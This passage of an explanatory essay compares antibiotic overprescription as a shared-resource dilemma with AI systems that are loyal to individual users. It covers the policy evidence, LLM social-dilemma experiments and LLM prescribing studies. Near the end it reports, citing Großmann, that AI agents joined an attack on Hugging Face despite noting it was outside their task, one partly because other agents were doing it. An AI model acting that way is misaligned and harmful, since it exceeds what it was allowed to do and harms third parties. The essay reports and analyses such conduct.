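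This objection is partly about loyalty, because a doctor may reasonably doubt that a sick person can judge when to start treatment. But it also seems to be partly about the doctor's own authority. A delayed prescription gives part of the decision back to the patient, and many patients turn out to want the drug less than their doctors assume.

Rapid tests reduce the doctor's uncertainty. One common test uses a drop of blood to measure C-reactive protein, which rises sharply in many serious bacterial infections. In 2013, Little and colleagues reported a trial in six European countries that trained doctors online to use this test. These doctors prescribed antibiotics to 33% of patients with respiratory infections, compared with 48% for doctors without the training. Training in how to talk to patients also lowered prescribing, with a rate of 36% for doctors who received it and 45% for those who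 did not.

A doctor loyal only to the patient has reason to welcome a good test, but testing takes time and money. A practice that must provide both may find it cheaper to prescribe without testing. Tests also don't always lower total antibiotic use. In the Danish simulations, better predictions identified additional patients to treat, and total prescribing rose slightly.

### What patients learn about the harm

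Posters and leaflets in the waiting room probably don't do much. Hallsworth and colleagues sent them to 777 of the practices in their trial, with the message that taking antibiotics unnecessarily may stop them working when people need them. Those practices prescribed antibiotics at a rate of 135 per 1,000 people, compared with 134 at the others.

A message may work better if patients hear it when they phone for an appointment. Sallis and colleagues asked some practices to play callers a recording that said the practice's GPs didn't prescribe antibiotics for colds and flu. The main comparison, of practices with both the poster and the recording, showed no significant effect. A secondary analysis that separated the two linked the recording to 18 fewer antibiotics per 1,000 people, with a range from 4 to 33. Some callers may have gone to a pharmacist instead of booking an appointment. That is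 fine if they had a cold, but the trial couldn't show whether anyone with a serious infection stayed away.

Doctors can also explain the harm in person, and they have to decide whose harm to mention. *A framework for implementing antibiotic stewardship in ambulatory care* describes an American programme that advises doctors' practices to present restraint to staff as a matter of patient safety. The programme appeals directly to staff's loyalty to their patients by pointing out that antibiotics cause 19% of emergency visits for harmful drug reactions.

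In *Do individual or societal consequences matter more?*, Sievert, Eitze and Betsch (2026) compared the two kinds of message in three online experiments with 3,057 women in Britain. Each woman imagined having a mild bladder infection. In the first two experiments, the imaginary doctor explained that half of such infections clear up without antibiotics, recommended a plant-based treatment and added an antibiotic prescription as a precaution. Some women also read that antibiotics can disrupt their own gut bacteria, some read that overuse makes the drugs less effective for others, some read both messages, and some read neither.

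In the first experiment, only the message about how resistance harms other people significantly lowered women's expectations of getting an antibiotic. The researchers then found that women considered the message about gut bacteria too technical, and simplified it. In the second experiment, both messages lowered expectations on a scale from 1 to 7, from 4.49 to 3.95 for the message about the woman's own gut and from 4.63 to 4.09 for the message about harm to others. Adding that women suffer more from resistance than men made no significant difference. The message about harm to others had less effect on women who had already read about the harm to themselves.

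Both messages lowered expectations in all three experiments. Neither seemed to damage trust in the doctor in the two experiments that measured it, though the evidence was less conclusive for the message about resistance. However, the women weren't in pain, and the researchers measured what the women expected, not what they took.

If the results hold for real patients, they offer a way to avoid part of the conflict. A patient who hears about the harm to strangers and decides to wait has made that harm one of her own concerns, so a doctor who then withholds the antibiotic is doing what she wants. Telling patients about the harm also addresses a worry arising from the Californian court's reasoning about consent, that a doctor might quietly withhold a drug for the public's sake. But this approach will help less in severe illness, where few patients would agree to an extra risk.

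### Bonuses for prescribing less

From April 2015, England used a scheme called the Quality Premium to reward the local NHS bodies that paid for care if GPs in their area prescribed fewer antibiotics and a smaller share of broad-spectrum ones. The GPs who made the prescribing decisions didn't receive the money. Bou-Antoun and colleagues found in 2018 that prescribing for respiratory infections dropped by about 3% when the scheme began. There were no areas outside the scheme to compare with, and other campaigns were running at the time.

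France tried information campaigns before it paid doctors to meet antibiotic targets. *Community-based interventions for management of antimicrobial resistance in Europe* cites a study in which antibiotic prescriptions fell by about 22% between 2000–2002 and 2006–2007, though the study had no control group. Gökkoca (2024), in *Antibiotic Stewardship in Primary Care*, cites later work showing that use rebounded after the campaigns. In 2012, France added antibiotics to its bonus scheme for doctors. One target is the rate of antibiotic prescriptions to low-risk patients. Another, added in 2017, is the share of prescriptions that are for broad-spectrum drugs the authorities want to protect.

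Gökkoca studied French GPs' prescriptions from 2014 to 2019 and estimates that the bonuses lowered the prescribing rate by about 2 percentage points. Because the scheme covered the whole country, the estimate relies on changes in the bonus rules and differences between regions. GPs reduced their prescribing more in places with more viral infections, where they had more useless prescriptions to cut.

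In 2019 the bonuses reduced antibiotic prescriptions by 7% for illnesses that don't need them, but by only 0.3% for illnesses that nearly always do. This is good evidence that loyalty to patients limits what doctors will do for money, because the bonus paid the same for every antibiotic avoided, yet French GPs mostly gave up the ones that did nothing for their patients.

The bonuses averaged €156 per doctor, about 0.2% of annual income, but Gökkoca puts the cost of each avoided prescription at about €14, more than half the €25 fee for a visit. The cost is high because the scheme rewards a low prescribing rate rather than an improvement, so it also pays doctors who always prescribed little. Michaelidis and colleagues estimated that one American prescription does $13 of harm to other people. On that estimate the scheme roughly breaks even, though the true harm could be several times larger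 or smaller.

Other payment schemes have had mixed results. Gökkoca describes a Swedish one that raised the share of narrow-spectrum antibiotics among children with respiratory infections. Only 8 of Sweden's 21 counties adopted it, and they may have differed from the rest. In California, doctors did worse on the antibiotic target after a bonus scheme began, apparently because other targets paid better. A German programme that included payments significantly reduced prescribing for uncomplicated infections, according to *Requirements for the rational use of antibiotics based on antibiotic stewardship*, but it also provided training, feedback and information for patients, so the payments may not have caused the reduction.

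A bonus for withholding treatment gives the doctor a personal interest that could conflict with the patient's. The French bonuses look too small to have done much damage, and doctors kept writing necessary prescriptions, which is reassuring. A bonus large enough to change decisions about strep throat or suspected pneumonia would be much harder to defend.

### Taxing antibiotics

Economists often recommend a tax on goods that harm third parties. If the tax equals the harm, buyers take the harm into account without having to care about strangers. In 2019, Giubilini argued for such a tax on antibiotics for people. In *Antibiotic resistance, drug prices, and entry*, Jia and Ma (2026) summarise the argument as the claim that we have a moral obligation to protect the common good. Giubilini concedes that a tax could make access to treatment less equal but thinks the emergency may justify it. The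 proposal covers mild illnesses that clear up by themselves, so the 70-year-old woman wouldn't pay the tax on treatment for her suspected kidney infection.

Jia and Ma compare kinds of markets, but their model also implies how large a tax should be. The model has two periods, and the more people take an antibiotic in the first, the more it costs to treat an infection in the second. At the best level of use, the last person treated in the first period gains exactly as much as their treatment adds to everyone's later costs.

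Suppose, with invented numbers, that people's benefit from the drug is spread evenly between €0 and €60 and the drug costs nothing to make. If everybody takes it now, resistance adds €30 to the cost of each later treatment.

| | Share treated now | Extra cost of each later treatment | Share treated later | Net benefit per person over both periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | 100% | €30 | 50% | €37.50 |
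| €20 tax now | 67% | €20 | 67% | €40 |

The tax discourages people who would gain less than €20 from the drug. Their loss is smaller than the gain to later patients. The last column counts the tax revenue as a benefit, since the government can return it to the public.

In Jia and Ma's model, insurers that ration antibiotics also leave consumers better off than a market with low prices does, because the insurers pay when the drugs stop working. A monopolist accounts for the whole later cost but charges too much. Both results assume the company will still serve the same population later, whereas a real insurer may lose its members to a competitor.

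Bokhari, Mariuzzo and Yan (2024), in *Antibacterial resistance and the cost of affecting demand*, used British sales from 2003 to 2013 to simulate taxes on doctors' practices. British patients who pay for prescriptions pay a fixed charge whatever the drug costs, but GPs have prescribing budgets and may respond to prices. The researchers looked especially at cephalosporins, quinolones and co-amoxiclav, the broad-spectrum drugs that British health officials most want to limit:

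| 20% tax on | Use of those broad-spectrum drugs | Use of all antibiotics | Yearly loss to consumers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All antibiotics | −29% | −13% | £19.9 million |
| Those broad-spectrum drugs only | −38% | −2% | £4.8 million |

The narrower tax mostly moves patients to other antibiotics. The estimates overstate the long-run losses because they leave out any benefit from slower resistance. No British government has tried such a tax, and the model's estimate of how doctors would react is based on ordinary price differences. A 20% tax on a cheap drug would add only pennies to a course, which a GP worried about pneumonia would be unlikely to notice.

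The tax's effect on a doctor's loyalty depends on who pays it. If the patient pays, a loyal doctor will consider the tax along with the drug's other drawbacks, and so will indirectly take account of the harm to strangers. But the tax will deter a poor patient more than a rich one with the same infection. If the practice pays, the patient isn't deterred, but the doctor's finances conflict with the patient's interests. An exemption for serious illness would help with both problems but would tempt doctors to exaggerate, as hospital restrictions do.

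Setting the right level is another difficulty, since estimates of the harm from one prescription vary so widely.

### Laws against sale without a prescription

Most countries require a prescription for antibiotics, but many don't enforce the rule. Brazil and Mexico began to enforce theirs in 2010. Santa-Ana-Tellez and colleagues reported in 2013 that retail sales of antibiotics fell in both countries when enforcement started.

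These laws put a prescriber between the buyer and the drug where there was none before, but they don't change a doctor's loyalty. How much they help depends on the prescriber. Many Mexican pharmacies responded by opening cheap doctors' offices next door, where patients can get a prescription and take it straight to the counter. A doctor who depends on the pharmacy for work has much the same incentives as the doctors in the Chinese hospitals. In Cambodia, Madagascar and Senegal, most of the antibiotics that children got were unnecessary, even though a health worker had made the decision.

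Strict enforcement can also kill people where there are too few doctors. If a child has pneumonia and the nearest clinic is a day's travel away, a shop may be the only source of antibiotics. Governments could train and license shopkeepers or community health workers to supply a few basic antibiotics, but this brings back some of the incentive to sell them.

### Managing a shared resource

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems that their users had sustained for generations without private ownership or control by a distant government. Successful groups tended to have clear rules about who could use the resource. Their members helped make the rules, watched each other, punished violations mildly at first and had easy ways to settle disputes. These groups are counterexamples to Hardin's tragedy of the commons.

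*Optimizing antibiotic prescribing* (Tarrant and colleagues, 2019) applies this approach to antibiotics and proposes seven strategies, several of which closely follow Ostrom's principles. The examples in the table are not from that paper.

| Strategy | Example outside hospitals |
|---|---|
| Define who may use the resource | Laws that require a prescription |
| Make the problem visible and immediate | Reports of resistance in the doctor's own town |
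| Let users take part in making the rules | Guidelines that local GPs write together |
| Monitor behaviour | England's published prescribing figures for each practice |
| Use reputation and social pressure | The Chief Medical Officer's letter |
| Bring incentives into line with the goal | A ban on doctors profiting from the drugs they prescribe |
| Provide ways to resolve conflicts | Few examples exist |

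Tarrant and colleagues acknowledge that antibiotics differ from most of the resources in this literature. Resistance is hard to see and seems far off, a single prescription has little visible connection to it, and the doctor acts on someone else's behalf. Fishers who take too much can see the catch shrink within a few seasons and suffer for it themselves, whereas a GP in Kronoberg who stopped prescribing trimethoprim saw almost nothing change.

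Still, the approach suggests that doctors might accept a small risk to their own patients more readily if they had helped to set the limit and could see colleagues keeping to it, because their patients would then gain from everyone else's restraint. The rule would be fairer to keep, although breaking it could still benefit an individual patient. Taxes and bonuses leave out this mutual restraint, but most of the trials of feedback already rely on doctors caring what their colleagues do.

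The missing row in the table reflects a real gap in practice. A hospital doctor who disagrees with a restriction can argue with a steward, but a GP who thinks the practice's target is unsafe for an unusually frail group of patients often has nobody to appeal to.

### Targets for countries

A government has a duty to its own citizens, so countries face much the same dilemma as doctors. If a country cuts its antibiotic use, its own patients bear any risk, but people abroad get part of the benefit.

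In a declaration adopted at a UN meeting in September 2024, governments agreed to reduce deaths associated with bacterial resistance by 10% by 2030, from an estimated 4.95 million in 2019. They also agreed that at least 70% of the antibiotics people use worldwide should come from the WHO's "Access" group, mostly narrow-spectrum drugs with a lower risk of causing resistance. An early draft included a 30% cut in antibiotic use on farms, but in the final text governments committed only to reduce it "meaningfully".

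Neither target for human medicine requires lower antibiotic use. The first uses the larger of the two death counts, which falls whenever people catch fewer severe infections, so clean water and vaccines could achieve it even if doctors prescribed no less. The second concerns shares of antibiotic use, so a country could meet it by prescribing more amoxicillin. These targets are sensible for countries where people still die for lack of basic antibiotics, but they put little pressure on rich countries that use too many.

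Progress on reducing deaths will also be hard to judge. The estimate of 4.71 million for 2021 is already 5% below the starting figure, but it comes from a later study with different methods, and many infections were less common during the pandemic.

The declaration asked the WHO and three other international agencies to update the global action plan by 2026 and to set up an independent scientific panel in 2025. The updated plan went to the World Health Assembly in draft in 2026 and is meant to run until 2036. The panel's job is to assess evidence for governments, somewhat as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does. Better evidence could help a good deal, because researchers still disagree about how much resistance would fall if people took fewer antibiotics. But a panel can't set national limits, and the declaration has no penalty for a country that misses a target.

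## What the case shows about AI systems loyal to their users

Countries, hospitals and doctors can all serve their own people well and still harm strangers. AI systems now also act for particular users, booking, buying, writing and negotiating for them. Much AI safety research is about making sure that a system does what its user or developer intends, which researchers call alignment. An individually aligned AI does what its own user or operator wants.

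The antibiotics case suggests a problem that aligning each AI system with its own user doesn't solve. In Colman and colleagues' game, every doctor was loyal to their patients, but all the patients ended up worse off because they shared a drug that became less effective with use. The proof doesn't depend on the doctors being human. If millions of AI systems each serve their own user faithfully, they could deplete something that all those users need, and making each system more loyal wouldn't help.

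The argument shows only that loyalty to each user can produce collective harm. Loyal AI systems cause such harm only if their users share something that can run out, just as loyal doctors cause it only if bacteria can become resistant to the drug they prescribe.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make a much larger claim of this kind in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. They warn of "gradual disempowerment", a slow and lasting loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI systems replace people in the work that keeps these running. They argue that institutions have served people tolerably well partly because they needed people. A state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits, for example, would have less reason to represent its citizens. They conclude that aligning individual AI systems with their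 designers' intentions is not enough, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, agrees and writes that the scenario can happen even if AI systems understand and obey their instructions and never rebel or collude. Competition causes the harm. Suppose one firm requires a manager to approve every important decision, which takes a day, while its rival lets an AI system decide in seconds. If the AI decides about as well as the manager, the rival wins the customers, and the first firm has to drop its rule or close. Each firm has a good reason to hand decisions to AI, even though neither wants a world in which people decide nothing.

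The podcaster Rob Wiblin objected to one of the paper's authors that if people own all the AI systems, they also receive the profits, so it isn't clear how they become poorer. Mowshowitz expects many owners to let their systems run without supervision, because owners who insist on control will lose to those who don't. But shareholders already leave nearly all decisions to managers and still collect dividends. The disagreement is largely about whether ownership would keep its value once the owners stopped taking part in decisions, and nobody has much evidence on that.

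Other critics think loyal AI is itself the remedy. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, argues that the risk would develop slowly enough for people to understand it as it emerged, and that powerful AI could help them respond, provided it wasn't badly misaligned. This reply doesn't require anyone to be public-spirited. A shareholder or politician could ask a loyal AI adviser, "Will I still have any say in ten years if we do this?" and reject the plan out of self-interest if the answer was no.

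The history of antibiotics supports only part of this reply. Fleming warned about resistance in 1945, and most of the doctors in Metlay's survey took it seriously, so a lack of foresight was never the main problem. The doctors lacked any assurance that others would hold back as well. Advice about the collective harm may also have little effect on what people want. In the first experiment by Sievert and colleagues, the message about harm to others accounted for only about 1% of the variation in women's expectations of getting an antibiotic.

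Still, people did coordinate when an authority could bind everyone, as the Chinese government did with colistin. AI advisers might make agreements to hold back easier to reach and check, which would be an advantage doctors didn't have in 1945. They might also tell each user, truthfully but unhelpfully, that the best outcome for that user is for everyone else to hold back.

### Matching the parts

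The comparison is easier to judge when its parts are laid side by side:

| Antibiotics | AI systems |
|---|---|
| Doctor | AI system acting for someone |
| Patient | User or operator |
| Effectiveness of the drugs | Something many users depend on, such as a fish stock or the capacity of a website |
| Stranger with a resistant infection | Other users, and people who use no AI at all |
| Prescribing guideline or hospital approval | Limit set by a developer, a platform or a government |

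Suppose 100 people each own a fishing boat, and each has an AI system that decides how hard to fish. The bay holds at most 400 tonnes of fish. Each season, a boat can fish with restraint and take 1/200 of the fish in the bay, or fish hard and take 1/100. The fish that remain then breed. If *R* tonnes remain, the next season starts with

*R* + 2*R*(1 − *R*/400)

tonnes, up to the limit of 400. When every boat shows restraint, the boats take 200 tonnes and the other 200 tonnes grow back to 400. When every boat fishes hard, nothing remains to breed.

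The formulas come from a game in Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*. The boats are an addition, and so are these totals for 20 seasons:

| Boats that fish hard | Catch of each boat that fishes hard | Catch of each restrained boat |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 40 tonnes |
| 1 | 79 tonnes | 39.6 tonnes |
| 50 | 12.5 tonnes | 6.2 tonnes |
| All 100 | 4 tonnes | |

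If the other boats don't react, an AI system loyal to one owner should fish hard, because this roughly doubles the owner's catch whether or not the others show restraint. If only one boat fishes hard, each of the other owners loses less than half a tonne over 20 seasons and would struggle to notice. But every owner gets only a tenth of what they would have caught under restraint if all 100 boats fish hard.

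Better foresight by each AI system wouldn't prevent this, since the calculation already covers all 20 seasons. A catch limit for every boat would prevent it, and each system could then do its best for its owner within the limit. Krockow and Tarrant recommend much the same division of labour between doctors and guidelines.

Willis and colleagues give an example closer to current AI, in which many assistants send requests to the same online service. Each can send as many as its user would like or send fewer, and if too many assistants don't limit their requests, the service slows down for everyone. Programs collecting text to train language models have already caused a similar problem, sending so many requests to some small code-hosting websites that the sites went down. Those programs were working for AI developers rather than ordinary users, but the people who relied on the sites had no part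 in the decision.

The time and attention of public officials are also a shared resource. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites research on institutions that have always relied on comments, applications and legal filings being slow to write. A resident whose AI assistant drafts a good objection to a building plan is better represented than before. But if 10,000 residents send such objections, the planners may not read any of them properly.

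### Language models in social dilemmas

Willis and colleagues tested how large language models (LLMs), the type of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, handle conflicts like the one between the boats. They used three small, inexpensive models: Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini. Each model read the rules of a game, described a strategy in words and then turned it into a program. The programs played one another for 20 rounds. This let the researchers run groups of up to 256 players without consulting a model at every move. A developer could also read a strategy before anyone used it.

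There were three games, including the one behind the fishing example. In the public goods game, each player can keep one unit or contribute it, and the game doubles all contributions and shares them equally among the players. A contributor gets back half of each unit given when there are four players, but only about 3% when there are 64. Selfish players in the larger group therefore have much more reason to keep their unit, although the group gains just as much from each contribution. In the collective risk game, everyone receives two units if at least half the players give up one, and nobody receives them otherwise.

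The researchers told the models to adopt either a selfish or a collective attitude, using four synonyms for each, such as "opportunistic" and "altruistic". They collected 9,216 strategies in all. The models largely did as they were told. Across every possible history of a short public goods game, these are the shares of decisions in which the strategies contributed:

| Model | Collective attitude | Selfish attitude |
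|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 39% | 14% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 67% | 9% |

Strategies meant to benefit the group didn't always achieve the best result for it. In the resource game, groups of 64 made up entirely of Gemini's collective strategies achieved only about half of the possible gain. In the collective risk game, large majorities of collective players contributed more than the group needed, which wasted some of their money.

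Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users, each with one of the three models and one of the two attitudes. After each set of games, a user compared results with another user chosen at random and was more likely to copy that user's choices if the other user had done better. The table shows the results after 2,000 rounds of copying. Total gain is on a scale from 0%, the worst possible result in the game, to 100%, the best.

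| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Total gain | Collective users, groups of 64 | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

In small groups, four collective players sometimes end up together by chance. They earn a lot, and other users copy them. A group of 64 almost always includes selfish players, who earn more than the collective players in it, so the selfish attitude spreads even though it makes everyone poorer.

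The experiment supports the logic of the argument well but is weaker evidence about real AI assistants. The researchers didn't test loyalty to a user directly. They told the models how selfish to be, and the link to users is an interpretation in which the attitude stands for a user's instructions and the program's winnings stand for the user's. An ordinary assistant gets a request such as "find me the cheapest flight", with no mention of selfishness. The most important question here is whether it would then behave like the selfish strategies or the collective ones, which the experiment didn't test.

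The players also couldn't talk, recognise one another or build a reputation, all of which help people cooperate. The models ran with little reasoning effort to save money. Stronger models might find better collective strategies, but they might also be better at exploiting others' restraint.

Großmann summarises several other experiments from 2026. In one, Shen and colleagues used models trained to follow the written principles of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Teams of these models reached business goals more effectively than single models but followed the ethical principles less well. In another, Nakamura and colleagues found that private communication could lead agents with a shared goal to pursue conflicting goals and lower the group's results.

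Großmann concludes that alignment does not "compose", meaning that a group of aligned systems isn't necessarily aligned. The experiments don't prove this because, as Großmann acknowledges, none of them established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned. They also differ from the antibiotic case because Nakamura's agents shared a goal and Shen's teams pursued common business goals, whereas doctors serve different patients who unknowingly compete for the same drug.

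### What language models recommend about antibiotics

Researchers have also tested language models more directly, by asking them which antibiotics to prescribe. *Large Language Model Recommendations for Empiric Antibiotics Versus Clinician Prescribing* (Antonie, Ionescu and colleagues, 2026) covers 493 patients admitted to a Bucharest hospital between 2020 and 2024. Their median age was 72, and most had pneumonia. The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 a structured summary of each patient's first 24 hours and the hospital's antibiotic resistance figures, then asked which antibiotics to start, without using its answers in treatment.

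The researchers compared the model's choices with the doctors', using rules set in advance. A choice broke the rules if it included one of three kinds of broad-spectrum or reserve antibiotic and the records showed no severe illness, risk of resistant bacteria or other accepted reason for it.

| Outcome | Doctors | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Broke the rules on these drugs | 17.0% | 4.9% |
| Included any of these drugs, justified or not | 58.6% | 39.6% |
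| Active against the patient's bacteria, where the laboratory could tell (158 patients) | 61% | 70% |

The last row is calculated from the study's counts. By these figures, the model used fewer of the drugs that hospitals want to keep in reserve, and its choices were somewhat more likely to work. If that result held up, much of the doctors' broader prescribing would not have helped their patients.

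These findings are open to doubt. Some of the information in the summaries may have entered the records only after the doctor prescribed, and the resistance figures covered the whole year, including later infections. A doctor may also have seen that a patient looked very ill without recording it, in which case a justified choice would count as a violation. The 158 patients with usable laboratory results weren't typical of the rest. The model recommended no antibiotic for five patients, which may or may not have been safe.

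The model took account of resistance by using local figures on which drugs were likely to work for this patient, as a doctor loyal only to the patient would. It is much less clear whether the model gave any weight to the people who might later catch resistant bacteria. Antonie and colleagues suspect that it mostly followed the defaults in treatment guidelines, whose authors had already considered those people. The scoring rules came partly from the same guidelines, so they favoured a model that follows the guidelines.

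*GP or ChatGPT?* (Nguyen, Amin and colleagues, 2025) also measured agreement with guidelines. The researchers gave 24 short case descriptions to six models and to four GPs, one each from Ireland, Britain, the United States and Norway. Half the cases called for an antibiotic. Depending on the model and the country, the models were right about whether to prescribe in 83% to 100% of cases, and the GPs in 83% to 92%. The study included only one GP per country, so its results are weak evidence about GPs in general.

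The models did worse on national differences. For Norway, they chose the recommended drug in only 50% to 67% of cases and cited the correct Norwegian guideline in at most 13%. Nguyen and colleagues think the models learned mainly from American material. A country that has kept resistance low may recommend narrower-spectrum drugs than American doctors use, so a model that applies American habits everywhere could undo some of that restraint even while following its users' instructions.

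These models are now old. (The article dates its tests to August 2025, five months after it was published, so the year was presumably 2024.) Most of the 31 studies reviewed in *Large Language Models in Infectious Diseases* (Gorenshtein, Klang and colleagues, 2026) also tested old models. On questions of antibiotic stewardship, the models agreed with specialists only about half the time. In one study of 44 real patients, 16% of GPT-4's recommendations were potentially harmful. Fourteen of the 31 studies judged answers by whether they matched a guideline, without considering the clinical context, so they can't show how a model would weigh a patient's interests against everyone else's.

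Some newer systems look up medical information before they answer. *Large Language Model–Based Clinical Decision Support for Antibiotic Selection and Dose Recommendation* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied this approach for hospital patients with pneumonia. The people who choose what such a system looks up have a lot of influence over how restrained its recommendations are. A hospital could load its own guidelines, and the model would then work within the limits the hospital had set.

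A patient with a cold who asks a chatbot how to get antibiotics is a different kind of user from the doctors discussed so far. A system that did what the patient wanted might explain which symptoms to mention, while one loyal to the patient's health would explain why the drug wouldn't help. Researchers testing whether a model weighs resistance as a harm to others would need cases in which the broad drug is slightly better for the patient, like that of the woman with the suspected kidney infection. They could present the same case twice, asking the model to act once for the patient and once for the hospital, and see whether the recommended drug changed.

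### What developers' rules say about harm to society

The companies that build the leading models publish rules that call for more than loyalty to the user. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, asks the model to weigh harm to third parties and society. It compares Claude to a building contractor who builds what the client wants but follows the safety codes that protect other people.

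This resembles the medical codes, which tell doctors that other people matter without settling how much. It also leaves room for the excuse that makes overprescription so hard to stop, that one course of antibiotics, like one boat in a bay, makes almost no difference. One of the factors Claude should consider is how much difference its own help makes. But the constitution also advises Claude to imagine everyone who might send the same request and choose the response that would be best as a general policy. A model that did this consistently would reason more like a guideline committee than a doctor at the bedside. The constitution applies similar thinking to public opinion. It warns that a system talking to so many people could have an outsized effect on society by nudging them towards its own views.

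The 2025 revision of OpenAI's Model Spec is more cautious about giving models a public role. It aims to prevent serious harm to users and others and rules out help with certain dangerous activities, but it also tells models not to adopt goals beyond their instructions, such as enforcing law or morality. There is a good case for this, since few people would want an assistant that secretly worked against them for the public's benefit, just as few patients would want such a doctor. But it means someone else has to set limits on small harms that add up.

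Neither document specifies how much a user should give up to protect a shared resource. The results from Shen's teams also suggest that written rules don't guarantee behaviour.

### Where the comparison fails

Much overprescription didn't come from loyalty to the patient or herd, so the medical evidence can't show how much damage purely loyal agents would do. The argument that they would do damage rests mainly on the mathematical models. AI systems can also be disloyal to their users. A company may design an assistant to keep people talking or to sell them things. Großmann describes an investigation of an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. During the attack, Großmann reports, agents noted that it was outside their task but continued, one of them partly because other agents were doing it. Better alignment with users would reduce harms like these, just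 as more loyal doctors would write fewer useless prescriptions.

A developer also has far more control over its models than any health authority has over doctors. The Chief Medical Officer's letter changed English GPs' prescribing only slightly, whereas an AI company can change how millions of assistants behave with one update. The update could spread restraint quickly, though a mistake in it would spread just as fast.

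This control can change the incentives too. Suppose four developers each supply the AI systems for 25 of the 100 boats, and one of them lets its systems fish hard while the rest show restraint. Over 20 seasons its customers catch 46 tonnes each instead of 40, and everybody else catches 23. But the fish stock shrinks. From the 13th season its customers catch less per season than they would have with restraint, and by about the 50th they have lost everything they gained. A single boat owner who fished hard alone would never reach that point. A developer that cared about its customers' long-term catch would therefore have a reason to restrain its systems that no individual owner has, much as a hospital has more reason than a single doctor to protect a drug.

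The developer may not care about the 50th season, though, because its customers can leave. A patient who wants a different answer has to find another doctor and wait for an appointment, while switching to a more compliant AI system may take a minute. In the boat example, the developer whose systems fish hard has the happiest customers for the first 12 seasons, which would put pressure on the others to follow. In the simulations by Willis and colleagues, the selfish attitude spreads in a similar way, because users copy whoever is doing better. The simulations leave out habit, brand loyalty and the trouble of switching, so the real process would probably be slower. Restraint by one company is therefore fragile unless its competitors or the law support it. Pig farmers had the same reason to want a ban that covered imported meat.

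Resistance is also easier to measure than many of the harms people fear from AI. A laboratory can test whether a drug still kills a bacterium, and researchers can follow the results for decades. No comparable test exists for whether citizens still have real influence over their government. Some shared losses from AI would be at least as easy to track as resistance, though, such as a website's response time or the number of filings a court receives.

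Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to develop ways of measuring human influence, and Mowshowitz asks what anyone would do about a bad result. Kulveit and colleagues also propose a tax on AI revenue, human oversight of important decisions, and limits on what AI systems may own. The tax is roughly comparable to the proposed tax on antibiotics, and the oversight to hospital approval rules. Mowshowitz objects that firms could disguise AI income as human income, as a vet can describe prevention as treatment. He also objects that people who must approve decisions they don't understand will tend to approve them all, whereas a hospital steward can at least check a prescription against a laboratory result.
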